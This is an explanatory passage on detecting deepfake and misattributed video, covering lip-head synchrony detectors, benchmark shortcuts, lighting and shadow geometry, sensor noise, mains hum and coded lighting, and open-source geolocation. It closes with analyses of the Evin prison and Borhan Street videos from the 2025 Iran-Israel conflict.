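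The weak scores for LatentSync and KeySync are less alarming than they look, because redrawing a mouth to fit its own soundtrack doesn't mislead anyone about what the person said. Face swaps are more worrying. An actor speaks, and software replaces the actor's face with the victim's while keeping the voice and the mouth movements. Lips and sound then match because the same person produced both. SpeechForensics scored between 0.64 and 0.80 on the four face-swap methods in BabelFake, presumably because the swap distorts the mouth a little.

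### Lips and head

If lip-sync tools have learned to match the mouth to the sound, a detector can look for other links that developers have had less reason to reproduce. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the link between lip and head movements. People move their heads slightly in rhythm with their speech. Many generators match the lip movements closely to the sound, but choose the head movements separately or copy them from other footage. Each movement can then look natural even when the two are badly coordinated.

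The detector LipDA turns the lip images into one vector and the movement of 468 facial landmarks into another, then measures the squared distance d² between them. For real clips, training penalises d², which pulls the two vectors together. For fakes, it penalises max(0, γ − d²), which pushes the vectors apart until d² reaches a set margin γ. A classifier then uses both vectors to label the clip real or fake, and the full version adds a measure of how well the lips match the sound.

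LipDA averaged 87.0% accuracy on five generators that were not in its training data, ranging from 78.8% on InfiniteTalk to 95.5% on OmniSync. It scored 88.2% on Wan-S2V, which generates the whole frame instead of editing a mouth. Without head movement, its accuracy on an older benchmark fell from 97.9% to 74.8%. So some links between parts of a speaking face have remained more reliable for detection than simple synchrony.

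The evidence has weak points, though. The tests included only 85 Wan-S2V clips, and the real clips came from a different collection than the material used to make the fakes, so LipDA may have benefited somewhat from differences between the collections. LipDA also examines five frames at a time, about a fifth of a second of ordinary video. That is short for a nod on a stressed word, and part of what it detects may be jitter.

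LipDA struggles when the speaker keeps still, looks down for long periods or has a covered face. A forger could exploit this by imitating a newsreader who hardly moves. Developers could also train generators to coordinate head and lip movements, as they did with lips and sound. The LipDA paper predicts that this will be much harder, because a given sentence largely determines the lip shapes but allows many natural head movements. That seems right for tools that generate head and lip movements separately, but it is less reassuring for models that learn the whole scene together.

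### Comparing the speaker with earlier footage

Some fakes are designed to keep the lips and sound in sync. For MOZAIC, Raza and colleagues used a voice converter that changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the words and their timing. Comparing the lips with the sound reveals little in such a clip, but a verifier who has a real recording of the supposed speaker can compare the clip's face and voice with it.

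This now requires far less footage. An earlier system, POI-Forensics, needed more than five minutes per person, while *Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses a single three-second clip. It extracts a compact description of face and voice from both the reference and the suspect video, compares them, and combines the result with a check of whether the lips match the sound. It reached an AUC of 0.994 on 200 clips from a Korean collection and 0.798 on FaceForensics++, an older collection of mostly face swaps and altered expressions.

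It is unclear how much the reference contributes to these scores. When Boo and colleagues removed the part of the detector that carries information from the reference clip, accuracy on their main benchmark fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%. The benchmark may have been too easy to show a benefit. Identity was harder to judge in MOZAIC, where models had to decide whether a clip was real and whether it showed the same person as a reference. The best fine-tuned model got both answers right 75.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

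A reference recording also offers less protection when the forger has access to it. Anyone can clone a politician's voice and face from published interviews, whereas a company may have unpublished recordings of its own finance director. Even so, if a forger adds a clone of someone's voice to real footage of that person, the voice and face match the same person, and the check then depends on errors in the clone.

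### Shortcuts, compression and thresholds

Some of the near-perfect scores in this field come from accidental flaws in the benchmarks. Chen and Xu (2026) report in *LADDER* that other researchers found that the fakes in two popular datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, begin with a short silence that the real clips lack. A detector can use this silence to separate real from fake almost perfectly, without comparing the voice with the lip movements.

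Some detectors rely heavily on the silence at the start of fake clips. MRDF-CE has a published AUC of 0.978 on AV-Deepfake1M, but when Wei retrained it and removed the opening silence from the test clips, the AUC was 0.501. With the silence removed, the supervised version of AVH-Align fell from 1.00 to 0.83. Detectors trained only on real video avoid this problem because their training data never pairs the silence with the label "fake".

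Chen and Xu found that frame rate was another giveaway in PolyGlotFake, a multilingual collection. A higher frame rate indicated a real video in French but a fake one in Russian, and their detector's results varied between languages accordingly. Converting the lip movements to the same frame rate removed most of the effect.

The MOZAIC benchmark was designed to remove such clues. Every clip has the same encoding and the same leading silence. Raza and colleagues also passed the real voices through a vocoder, software that rebuilds a sound wave and leaves traces in converted voices, so that those traces would not identify the fakes. The task was to decide whether the picture, the voice, both or neither was fake. The best trained detector was right 98.4% of the time, but only 78.3% when the test used a face-swap tool left out of its training, so removing the clues did not solve the problem of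 new generators.

General-purpose AI models did poorly on the same task without special training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 12 tested, was 35.6% accurate and caught 7.5% of the fakes in which only the voice was false. Training helps a good deal. *Leveraging large multimodal models for audio-video deepfake detection* (2026) reports 85.1% accuracy for a fine-tuned model on another benchmark, with generators and languages the model hadn't seen before.

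Compression weakens detection because it discards the fine detail and small movements that detectors rely on. In Chen and Xu's tests, the AUC of their own detector, LADDER, fell from 0.917 on good-quality video to 0.728 on heavily compressed video. LADDER follows 64 points around the lips and uses no sound. The AUC of a competing detector, which examines the pixels of the mouth, fell from 0.943 to 0.726. She et al. report almost no loss from compression for LipDA, but their test was probably easier because they used still-image compression and fakes from two 2020 tools.

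A threshold for calling clips fake that works on one collection can also raise many false alarms on another. Chen and Xu set LADDER's threshold to give 1% false alarms on the collection used for training. The same threshold gave 15% to 26% on another collection, and 35% to 78% across the languages of PolyGlotFake. In a newsroom that receives 49 real clips for every fake, a 35% rate would wrongly flag about 17 real clips per fake. The AUC doesn't show this problem because it depends only on how a detector ranks clips. In tests by She and colleagues, LipDA kept an AUC of 0.98 after they added light noise to the sound, but its accuracy fell to 70%.

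This error is easy to correct. Resetting the threshold with 20 real videos from the new source brought LADDER's false alarms down to 3.5% or less. A bank could do this with recordings from its own app, and a newsroom with verified clips from the same platform. But a stricter threshold for calling a clip fake lets more fakes through.

### One model, two tracks

Most of the lip-sync tools in these tests start with finished audio and draw a face to match. Wan-S2V also starts with finished audio, but it generates the whole frame. Models such as MAGI-2 generate speech and picture together, so they may have no separate stage where a mismatch could arise.

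Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, tested whether comparing sound with picture can still expose fakes in videos of things other than talking faces. They used a network that converts both into vectors, and treated low similarity between the vectors as suspicious. The AUC was 0.825 on FakeAVCeleb, but 0.403 on MVAD, a collection of AI-generated video of general scenes, because sound and picture tended to match better in the fakes than in the real clips.

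The lower score shows that a verifier can't treat a poor match as a sign of forgery in every kind of video. Real videos often have music, a narrator or off-screen noise. The explosion clip from the earlier sections, for example, might be real and have a loud conversation behind the camera. For the same reason, the lower score doesn't show by itself that generating both tracks together defeats the check.

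Distrusting clips in which the voice matches the face too well would not be reliable either. This rule would fail on FakeAVCeleb, where the fakes match worse than the real clips, and a forger could defeat it by shifting the sound by a few hundredths of a second.

A match between voice and face becomes weaker evidence that a clip is real as more fakes come from models that align the two automatically. If half of all fakes of people talking came from such models, and those fakes always passed the check, a pass could at most double the odds that a clip is real. A clear mismatch between the voice and a speaking face would still be useful evidence of tampering if the verifier had ruled out dubbing and a recording fault.

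A detector can also check the sound and the picture for flaws without comparing them. Peng and colleagues built one that estimates the probability that each track is fake and uses the higher of the two. It won a 2026 competition for detecting AI-generated video with sound. Using the higher probability causes more false alarms, as does any rule that rejects a clip for failing a single check.

A generated voice can match the lip movements exactly and still conflict with the setting, for example by echoing as if in a large hall while the picture shows the speaker in a parked car.

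## Whether a recording obeys physics and matches its device

The checks in this section compare a file with something the forger doesn't control, such as the laws of sound, the geometry of light, the traces a particular camera or other recorder leaves, the electricity grid or the lamps in a room. For example, a fake voice may match the speaker's lips but have an echo that doesn't fit the room. However, the forger still controls the file and can study most of these references before making the fake.

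### Shadows, edges and reflections

Light travels in straight lines, so a point on an object, the matching point on its shadow and the light source lie on one line. A camera keeps straight lines in the scene straight in the picture, apart from some lens distortion. The image-forensics specialist Hany Farid uses this as a test in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*. The examiner draws a line from each shadow point through the matching point on the object and checks whether all the lines meet at one point.

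Suppose a print shows a sunlit street, with positions measured in centimetres from its lower left corner, first across and then up. One lamp post has its top at (4, 8) and the tip of its shadow at (1, 2). Another has its top at (15, 10) and its shadow tip at (17, 6). The lines through these pairs of points meet at (10, 20), so the sun must be there, even if that is beyond the edge of the print. Two lines nearly always meet somewhere, so the test needs at least one more. A man between the posts has the top of his head at (12, 10). His shadow should end at a point on the line from the sun through his head, such as (13, 5). If it ends at (11, 5) instead, his line passes through (14, 20) and misses the sun by 4 cm. Misplacing the shadow tip by a millimetre would move the line by only about 2 mm at that height, so careless measurement can't explain the gap.

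The rule holds even when a shadow falls on a slope or a wall. If the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet below the horizon instead of in the sky.

Parallel edges give a similar test. A building's window sills and roof line are parallel, so in a picture they should converge on one vanishing point, as railway tracks do. The imaginary lines joining each point to its reflection in a mirror are also parallel, so they too should meet at one point in the picture.

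These tests need no reference data and work on a single frame, but they need sharp points to measure, such as the corner of a box. If the lines are nearly parallel, a tiny error in marking them moves the point where they meet a long way. A clear failure is strong evidence of manipulation once the examiner has ruled out lens distortion and a second light source. A pass is much weaker evidence that footage can be trusted. Real footage with a false caption passes, and so does conventional computer graphics, because, as Farid notes, the software calculates shadows from a three-dimensional model.

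### Whether generators still get the geometry wrong

AI generators learn from pictures and usually have no explicit model of the scene, which is why early ones made many geometric mistakes. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) measured how well such mistakes reveal generated images. They trained three classifiers without giving them the pixels: one used the lines in each image, another its perspective, and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows. They tested these only on images that an ordinary pixel-based classifier had misclassified or had difficulty with. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. Images that passed the line analysis often failed the shadow analysis, so it is worth running both.

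Those generators are old now. *ControlVP* (2025) found inconsistent vanishing points in images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, which are also some way behind current models. Farid was still using vanishing points and shadows in July 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025). The article's claim that AI photos "lack coherent vanishing points" is too sweeping to use as a rule.

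Tests from 2026 give conflicting results on lighting. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 image models from the past four years to add two matte grey spheres to photographs of rooms with a single light source. The shading on a sphere reveals where the light comes from, and a real sphere in the original photograph showed the correct shading. Lighting accuracy had not improved over the four years. The models tended to light the spheres from the front, and their errors were larger the farther the real light was from that position.

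*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) is more favourable to the generators. It compared AI edits with about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, taken before and after someone physically switched a light on or off. The best models were "remarkably consistent" with real physics, although all of them made more errors in areas that received little of the light. The two results are compatible because this one describes the best models and the other describes a trend across 16. The other study also tested a different task, adding an object to a real photograph, which is closer to what most forgers do.

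*Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested whether the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext could add a missing shadow in the right direction. Three people judged which of three broad directions each shadow fell in. The direction was correct 85.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the picture already contained a shadow pointing the wrong way, the editor corrected it in 83.2% of cases. A shadow can fall in the right broad direction and still fail the line test, but a forger can run the same test and keep generating images until one passes.

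The verifier's side is hard to automate. None of the vision-language models in that study (AI systems that answer questions about pictures) could judge shadow consistency as well as the editor could draw it. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) describes another risk. Researchers often create a wrong shadow for a test by transferring one from another picture, and a model can then learn to spot the edge of the transferred patch without learning anything about shadow direction. Such a model would miss a wrong shadow that a generator had drawn with no such edge.

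Video gives a verifier more to check, because the whole scene must stay consistent as the camera moves. *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the camera's position separately from different parts of the frame. The estimates should agree in a real clip, but they often disagree in a generated one. *Grab-3D* (Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers, 2025) tracks vanishing points from frame to frame. The points moved smoothly in real clips and jittered in generated ones. The Grab-3D detector beat earlier ones by 14.9% on the F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms. The test set included 304 clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Runway's Gen-4, none of which the detector had trained on.

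That result doesn't carry over to an ordinary news clip. Chen and colleagues used only scenes where nothing but the camera moved. They also took the lens settings for each fake from the real video it imitated, which a verifier can't do with an unknown clip. Most of the real training clips ran at 30 frames a second, while all the generated ones ran at 8 or 16. Anything in view moves further between frames at a lower frame rate, so the detector may have learned partly from that difference.

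Developers can also use geometric tests to train better generators. If a camera moves through a still scene, a point in one frame can appear only along a particular line in the next. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025) trained a generator to prefer videos that obey this rule, which cut its average geometric error by 31%. The share of its videos that viewers judged consistent rose from 54% to 72%. *VideoGPA* (2026) noted that a frozen or badly corrupted clip can still satisfy a rule about pairs of frames, so it trained on whether all the frames fit a single three-dimensional scene. *MirrorWorld* (2026) trained a model on mirror reflections, which earlier generators drew with little relation to the room.

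Synchrony tests also became less reliable once developers of lip-sync tools began training against them. Geometric tests will probably stay useful for longer, since a street scene contains far more relations to get right than a mouth does. But passing them will be weaker evidence of authenticity with each generation of models.

### The sensor's noise pattern

A camera's sensor has tiny manufacturing faults. One pixel may be 1% too sensitive, recording 101 where it should record 100. The pattern of these errors differs from sensor to sensor and stays the same for years. Specialists call this pattern photo response non-uniformity, or PRNU. *Compression effects and scene details on the source camera identification* (2024) describes sensor noise as the most widely used way to identify the camera behind a photograph or video.

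To learn a camera's pattern, an examiner needs the camera or a set of pictures that certainly came from it. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, used 20 pictures per phone. Software smooths each picture to get a version D without noise, then subtracts D from the original to leave a residual R. The estimated error at each pixel is

K = Σ RₗDₗ / Σ Dₗ²

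where the sums run over the pictures. For the pixel above, with residuals of 1 and 2 at brightness levels of 100 and 200, K is (1 × 100 + 2 × 200) / (100² + 200²), or 0.01, which is the 1% error. Real residuals also contain random noise and bits of the scene, and combining many pictures reduces both.

To test a new picture, the software multiplies the pattern by the picture's brightness and measures how strongly the result correlates with the picture's own residual. The score is the square of this correlation divided by the average squared correlation when the pattern is shifted out of place. A true match gives a sharp peak at the correct position and therefore a high score. *Forensic Camera Identification* (Martin, Maxion and Newman, 2024) describes a well-known 2009 test on 1,053,580 Flickr images from about 6,900 cameras. The test used a score threshold of 60, which later studies often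 adopted.

That threshold no longer works on new phones. Phones now process their pictures heavily. In *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva warned that this processing may leave similar marks in pictures from different phones of the same model. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río traced some false matches to diagonal patterns in Samsung phone pictures, and found that unprocessed raw images avoid them. When Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones, limiting false matches to 5% required a threshold of 1,527 for one group of iPhones and 2,652 for one group of Pixels.

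Loison and colleagues propose a simple correction. They take the score for the suspected phone and subtract the average score for other phones with the same model and software, which removes much of what the phones share. The table gives the share of true matches each method found when 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone also counted as matches.

| Phone | Standard score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
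| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |

With the corrected score, a match on the first iPhone group is about 19 times as likely if the suspected phone took the picture as if another phone in the group did. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the ratio is 12. These ratios are useful to a newsroom, but a court would want a false match rate far below 5%. Loison and colleagues don't consider the method ready for casework, because no group had more than six phones and the correction assumes that the true phone is among the candidates. They also compared only phones of the same model and software, which is the hardest case, and did not test generated images.

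A witness who sends a newsroom a picture can also send 20 others from the same phone, or hand over the phone, but an anonymous clip of an explosion comes with neither. If the clip has been through social media, compression will also have removed much of the fine detail that carries the pattern. Zooming, cropping and video stabilisation move pixels out of position, so the examiner has to undo them before comparing the pattern.

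Anyone with enough full-quality pictures from a phone can also calculate its pattern and multiply it into a fake, so a match is weaker evidence when the photographer posts original files online.

### Mains hum

Mains electricity alternates 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country, and microphones near it often pick up a faint hum. The frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change, in nearly the same way across a whole grid. An examiner can plot the hum's frequency over the course of a recording and compare the curve with a log of the grid's frequency. The best match shows when the recording was made, and a sudden jump in the curve may reveal a cut.

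This requires a log from the right grid that covers the right period, and a fairly long recording. A week contains about 600,000 possible starting points one second apart, and a short curve will resemble the log at many of them. *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* (2020) recommends more than two minutes of sound to search one week when the hum is faint. Matching failed when the hum was 30 decibels weaker than the other sound, or a thousandth of its power. A clearer hum allows a shorter recording. Phone microphones and audio compression can weaken low frequencies, which makes the hum harder to recover.

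Generated clips of 15 to 30 seconds are too short to date by their mains hum unless the hum is strong or the verifier already knows roughly when the recording was supposedly made. For longer recordings, a clear match to another day is strong evidence against the claimed date. A match to the claimed date is weaker evidence that the recording is genuine, because some grid operators publish their frequency data and a forger can use it to synthesise the hum for any past moment.

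### A secret flicker in the lights

Verifiers could gain an advantage by keeping the reference secret. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) encode a room's lighting before filming starts by making the lamps flicker slightly in a random-looking pattern, which the operator records. Any camera in the room captures the flicker, so the method works on footage from strangers' phones.

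If a lamp has steady brightness l and a small code c(t), a surface that reflects a share r of the light appears in the video as

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

where n(t) is noise. To recover r, the software multiplies each frame's brightness by the code, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared code values. Suppose that l is 200, r is 0.5 and the code runs +1, −1, +1, −1. Without noise, the surface measures 100.5, 99.5, 100.5 and 99.5. Multiplying by the code and adding gives 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5, the correct value. An object that a forger has pasted in at a constant brightness of 100 gives 0.

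Repeating this for every pixel produces what Michael and colleagues call a code image, which shows the room as if only the coded lamp were lit. A pasted object appears black in it and casts no shadow. The code also shows when each part of the video was recorded, because the software can find the stretch of code that matches it. In a staged interview where a forger had replaced an answer with footage from an earlier sound check, the code showed that the answer was recorded before the question was asked.

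Michael and colleagues filmed nine real scenes, including a lecture, an outdoor scene and a public event where more than 100 people didn't notice the flicker. They produced the flicker with either a commercial LED light that costs less than $50, with a modified dimming circuit, or an ordinary computer screen. They kept it between 2 and 9 cycles a second, slow enough for a camera at 24 frames a second to capture and fast enough to avoid disrupting the camera's automatic exposure. After compression by YouTube and Reddit, they could still use the code to detect cuts and correctly identify a clip slowed to 0.6 times its original speed.

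Most of the experiments used 450 frames at a time, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of frames, so a clip a quarter as long has half the ratio.

The study reports signal strength and worked cases but no rates of missed fakes or false alarms, so readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from it. Part of a code image can be black for innocent reasons, such as dark surfaces, overexposure or shadow. Constant movement blurs the image. In the outdoor scene, sunlight drowned out the code until the software focused on shaded areas. Extreme compression damages the code images before it damages the timing.

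Some edits also preserve the flicker. If a forger darkens a banner by multiplying its brightness by 0.8, the flicker shrinks in proportion, so the banner looks like one of a darker colour. A forger with genuine footage can also try to estimate the code, but in the attacks that Michael and colleagues tried, even small errors in the estimate tended to leave visible traces. A forger who stole the code would still have to show how each added object looks under the coded lamp alone. This is difficult, but image editors that can convincingly switch a lamp on and off can already do part of it.

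*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) varies the colour of LED lights instead of their brightness, and can embed up to 128 bits in a ten-second clip. Both methods suit a parliament or a press room, where the operator controls the lamps and can keep the code safe, but they cannot help verify footage of an explosion in a street where nobody had installed such lights.

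### Filming a screen

A forger can play a fake on a good monitor and film it with an ordinary phone. The new file has the phone's genuine sensor noise, and a phone that signs its files would sign this one too. If the phone records the sound through the air, it may also pick up the hum of the forger's room, which would date the filming rather than the supposed event.

Filming a fake as it plays on a screen does not correct its geometry. Straight lines on a flat screen stay straight in the new picture, so shadow lines meet at one point only if they did in the original. Filming also does not add a room's secret lighting code to a fake that lacked one. But a verifier who relies on the noise pattern alone can identify only the phone that made the file, and can't tell whether it was filming a monitor.

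## Matching footage to a place and a time

A sensor's noise pattern can at best identify the phone that made a recording. Open-source investigators want to know where and when the recording was made, so they compare what it shows with maps, older pictures, weather records and the position of the sun.

The method is older than generative AI and is still often used on genuine footage with a false caption. Such footage made up about three quarters of the misleading videos in the study of X posts described earlier.

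### Finding the earliest copy

Investigators usually begin by looking for the oldest and sharpest copy of a clip, because social media platforms compress uploads and strip out most of their metadata, leaving less evidence in later copies. If they find a copy older than the supposed event, the caption is false and they can stop there. *Visual Verification in OSINT*, from the practitioner blog projectosint, recommends searching with Google Images, with TinEye, which finds near-identical copies and their publication history, and with Yandex, which does better on faces and Russian-language material. These engines search for still images, so investigators search for several frames from a video.

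In June 2025, after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, people shared a video of an explosion as footage of the strike on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Eurovision News Spotlight's *U.S. strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* traced the video to a news report of 16 December 2024 about Israeli strikes near the Syrian port of Tartous.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because neither a genuine new clip nor a newly generated one has earlier copies. Small edits can also hide a copy. That same month, a network of fake accounts on X posted night-time videos of Iranians shouting slogans against their leader, and claimed to have filmed some of them in their own neighbourhoods. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, showed that an unrelated account had posted one of these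 videos six days earlier. The network had cropped the picture and enhanced its colours, but the roof, a light, the foliage and an antenna matched.

### Matching the place

If investigators find no earlier copy of the clip, they list its fixed features and look for the same arrangement on a map. GIJN's *Uncovering AI’s Human Cost*, a guide for reporters, suggests Google Street View for shopfronts, road markings and utility poles, and Google Earth Pro for terrain and buildings. When there are few clues, a search tool from the investigative group Bellingcat can find places on OpenStreetMap where particular features lie close together.

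One feature rarely identifies a place, but several together can. As an invented example, suppose one street in 100 has a church, one in 50 has a tram line and one in 200 has a petrol station. If the features were unrelated, only one street in a million would have all three, so a match in a city of 10,000 streets would hardly ever be a coincidence. Real features tend to cluster, which makes coincidences more common than this, but the order of the buildings and the angles between them narrow the search again.

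Eurovision News Spotlight located another supposed Fordow video by matching two pylons in it to the Shahran oil depot in Tehran, which Israel had struck earlier that month. DW rejected other supposed footage of the raid without identifying where it came from, because it showed a grassy field in daylight and the raid had taken place in the mountains at night.

Sometimes a clip shows too little to be matched to a place. Full Fact's *From London to Java* describes a video that one account placed in London and another in Indonesia. The fact-checkers found a similar compilation, apparently from the same area, with a sign and clearer views of the buildings that they could compare with a map.

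### Estimating the hour and the date

Shadows can show the time of day. If the sun is at an angle e above the horizon, an upright object of height h on level ground casts a shadow of length s, and

tan e = h / s

Suppose the clip of the street explosion supposedly comes from Tehran on 15 June, and shows a 6-metre lamp post with a 4.5-metre shadow. Then tan e is 6/4.5, or 1.33, and the sun is about 53 degrees above the horizon. To convert this into a time, the investigator uses

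sin e = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

where φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's angle north of the equator on that date. H is the angle the Earth turns between the moment of filming and solar noon, when the sun is highest. With φ at 35.8 degrees and δ at 23.3, H comes to about 40 degrees. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the clip dates from about 2 hours and 40 minutes before or after solar noon. In Tehran on that date, solar noon is at about 12:05, which gives 9:25 in the morning or 2:45 in the afternoon. The direction of the shadow decides between them, since it points west in the morning and east in the afternoon. Free tools such as SunCalc do this calculation.

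Measuring the shadow 10% too long would shift the estimated time by about 13 minutes. Near noon, when the sun's height changes slowly, the same error could shift it by nearly half an hour. Perspective also distorts lengths in a picture, so it is often better to find both ends of the shadow on a satellite image and measure the distance there.

Shadows are less useful for finding the date. The sun follows almost the same path around 20 April as around 22 August, and if an investigator knows neither the hour nor the date, one shadow length fits many combinations of the two. Other clues help with the date, such as leaves on trees, rain that weather records can confirm, advertisements and half-finished buildings. Google Earth Pro's older satellite images can show when a building went up.

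A timestamp on a picture proves little, because anyone can add one. For the Reuters Institute article, WITNESS's staff used an AI editor to make a burnt-out supermarket in Kut, Iraq, look intact, and stamped the picture 15 October 2025. The location was real and the shadows seemed to fit the printed hour, but the building had burned down in July. An investigator would need to know about the fire, or look for recent news of the building, to notice that the date was false.

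### The Evin prison video

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. During the strikes, an X account called KarNiloufar posted six seconds of grainy black-and-white footage, apparently from a security camera, in which an explosion destroys the prison's entrance. Fittarelli and colleagues found that the account belonged to a network of more than 50 fake profiles, which they named PRISONBREAK. The table combines their timeline with Human Rights Watch's times for the strikes, which are based partly on satellite and thermal data.

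| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account announces an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | KarNiloufar posts the fake video |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | A PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the blasts |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:33 | Another PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the blasts |
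| 12:36 | The network begins urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

At 12:09 an account called TelAviv_Tehran, which openly uses an AI-generated presenter, also posted an AI-made video of the prison on fire. Fittarelli and colleagues have medium confidence that this account coordinated with the network to some extent. Two days later the network was circulating a fake BBC Persian report that included the video of the gate. Someone checking the original clip could therefore have found posts about hearing the explosion, a second video and what looked like a BBC report, but the same people were probably behind all of them.

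Few people responded to the calls to free the prisoners, although one call with a video attached received 46,000 views. The clip of the gate spread much further. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it about an hour after it appeared, and the *New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or mentioned it before removing it.

The clip passed the basic checks. Israel had announced the strike, the gate was in the right place and Street View showed the same entrance. NZCity's *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), a copy of an ABC News report, adds that investigators could geolocate other videos of smoke around the prison.

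An old photograph showed that the video was fake. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found a picture of the gate in a Persian-language Voice of America article from May 2023, and traced it to what was probably its original posting on X that January. In both the photograph and the video, the same tiles were missing to the left of the entrance and the same shrubs in the corner were bare. The tiles prove little by themselves, since a wall can go unrepaired for two years. The shrubs are much stronger evidence, because photographs taken at the prison after the strike show plants in full leaf. GetReal, Hany Farid's detection company, found that the old photograph matched the video's first frame.

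The ABC News report noted another clue, the English label "CAMERA 07" in a Persian-speaking country, and the straight lines of a door wobbled after the explosion. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* mentions an incorrect sign above the door. Shadows could have provided another test if the sun was shining in the old photograph. At noon, a 3-metre gatepost in Tehran would have cast a shadow less than a metre long during the strikes, but more than 4 metres long in mid-January.

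The evidence that the clip was fake is much stronger than the evidence that AI made it. Farid told ABC that the clip's quality was too poor for proper forensic analysis, but thought it "more likely" that someone had animated the photograph with an AI video generator. DW concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, also judged AI "likely", with support from WITNESS's panel of deepfake experts. They date the source photograph's publication to 2021, so its exact origin is unsettled. But either date is years before the strike, and a camera filming in June 2025 could not have recorded the bare shrubs of an older winter photograph.

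Farid published his doubts the day after the strike, and DW's article came three days after that. Both came soon enough for corrections but much too late to stop newsrooms from using the clip. The forger had made the search harder by removing the colour and imitating poor security camera footage.

It is less clear who made the fake. Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that PRISONBREAK was a coordinated network of invented people. Its operators created every account in 2023 but made 99.5% of their posts after January 2025, mostly during office hours. They registered about half the accounts with the same unusual email domain. The researchers conclude that an Israeli government agency or a contractor most likely ran the network, but they cannot prove it. They consider American involvement possible but less likely.

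Much of the case against Israel rests on the claim that the network must have known about the attack in advance. The 12:05 post is weaker evidence of this than it first appears, because it came 48 minutes after the first strike and animating one photograph can take only a few minutes. GetReal traced the earliest version of the clip to a Telegram channel called Iran Human Rights Society, so the network may have copied it. A second, professionally edited video, which KarNiloufar posted within an hour of the last strike, is better evidence of preparation.

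### The Borhan Street video

Investigators never agreed about the Borhan Street video, which shows the Israeli attack on Tehran's Tajrish district on 15 June. In it, one explosion goes off in the upper floors of a building, and another in the road throws waiting cars and motorcycles into the air. WITNESS's experts suspected AI manipulation, but Alimardani and Gregory report that BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery.

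BBC Persian (2025) was more confident, reporting that it had confirmed the video's authenticity by comparing it with footage from just after the attack and with later images of the repairs. The strength of this evidence depends on when the video came out. Alimardani and Gregory, like the Reuters Institute article, say that it circulated on 15 June. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) reports that Iranian state television aired it on 3 July, and the next day BBC Persian described it as newly released. If the later date is right, a forger would have had 18 days to study the published footage of the damage and copy it. A match with unpublished pictures of the repairs would be much better evidence, because an outside forger could not have seen them.

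A shopkeeper also described something similar, telling IRNA, Iran's state news agency, that the second missile had thrown cars several metres into the air. He or she said the attack happened "on Sunday", so the interview probably dates from the same week, before the video's release. The interview supports what the video shows of the explosion, but the Iranian state controls both IRNA and the broadcaster that aired the footage.

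The shopkeeper put the first strike at around 3 pm, but The New Arab places both strikes in the late-afternoon rush hour. A 6-metre lamp post in Tehran would have cast a shadow of about 5 metres at 3 pm that day and about 12 metres at 5 pm. If the sharper copy of the video that a journalist later released shows a sunlit post, an investigator could use the post's shadow to choose between the two times.

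The forensic evidence is hard to interpret because the clip is a recording of a screen showing security footage. Filming a screen can blur details and remove traces of editing, so neither the blurred patches that WITNESS's experts noticed nor the lack of conclusive traces is strong evidence either way. The video is probably genuine, though someone may have retouched part of it. A forger in mid-2025 would have had to reproduce a busy junction, two explosions and damage that matched later footage, and WITNESS's staff thought that generators could not yet copy real places reliably.

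### What a correct location proves

In the Reuters Institute article, writers from WITNESS say that much open-source work relies on an assumption: "If you can locate it, it is more likely to be real." They argue that a correct location shows only that an event could plausibly have happened there, not that the file is a genuine recording of it. They consider the assumption riskiest when a clip is the only source or introduces a new claim.

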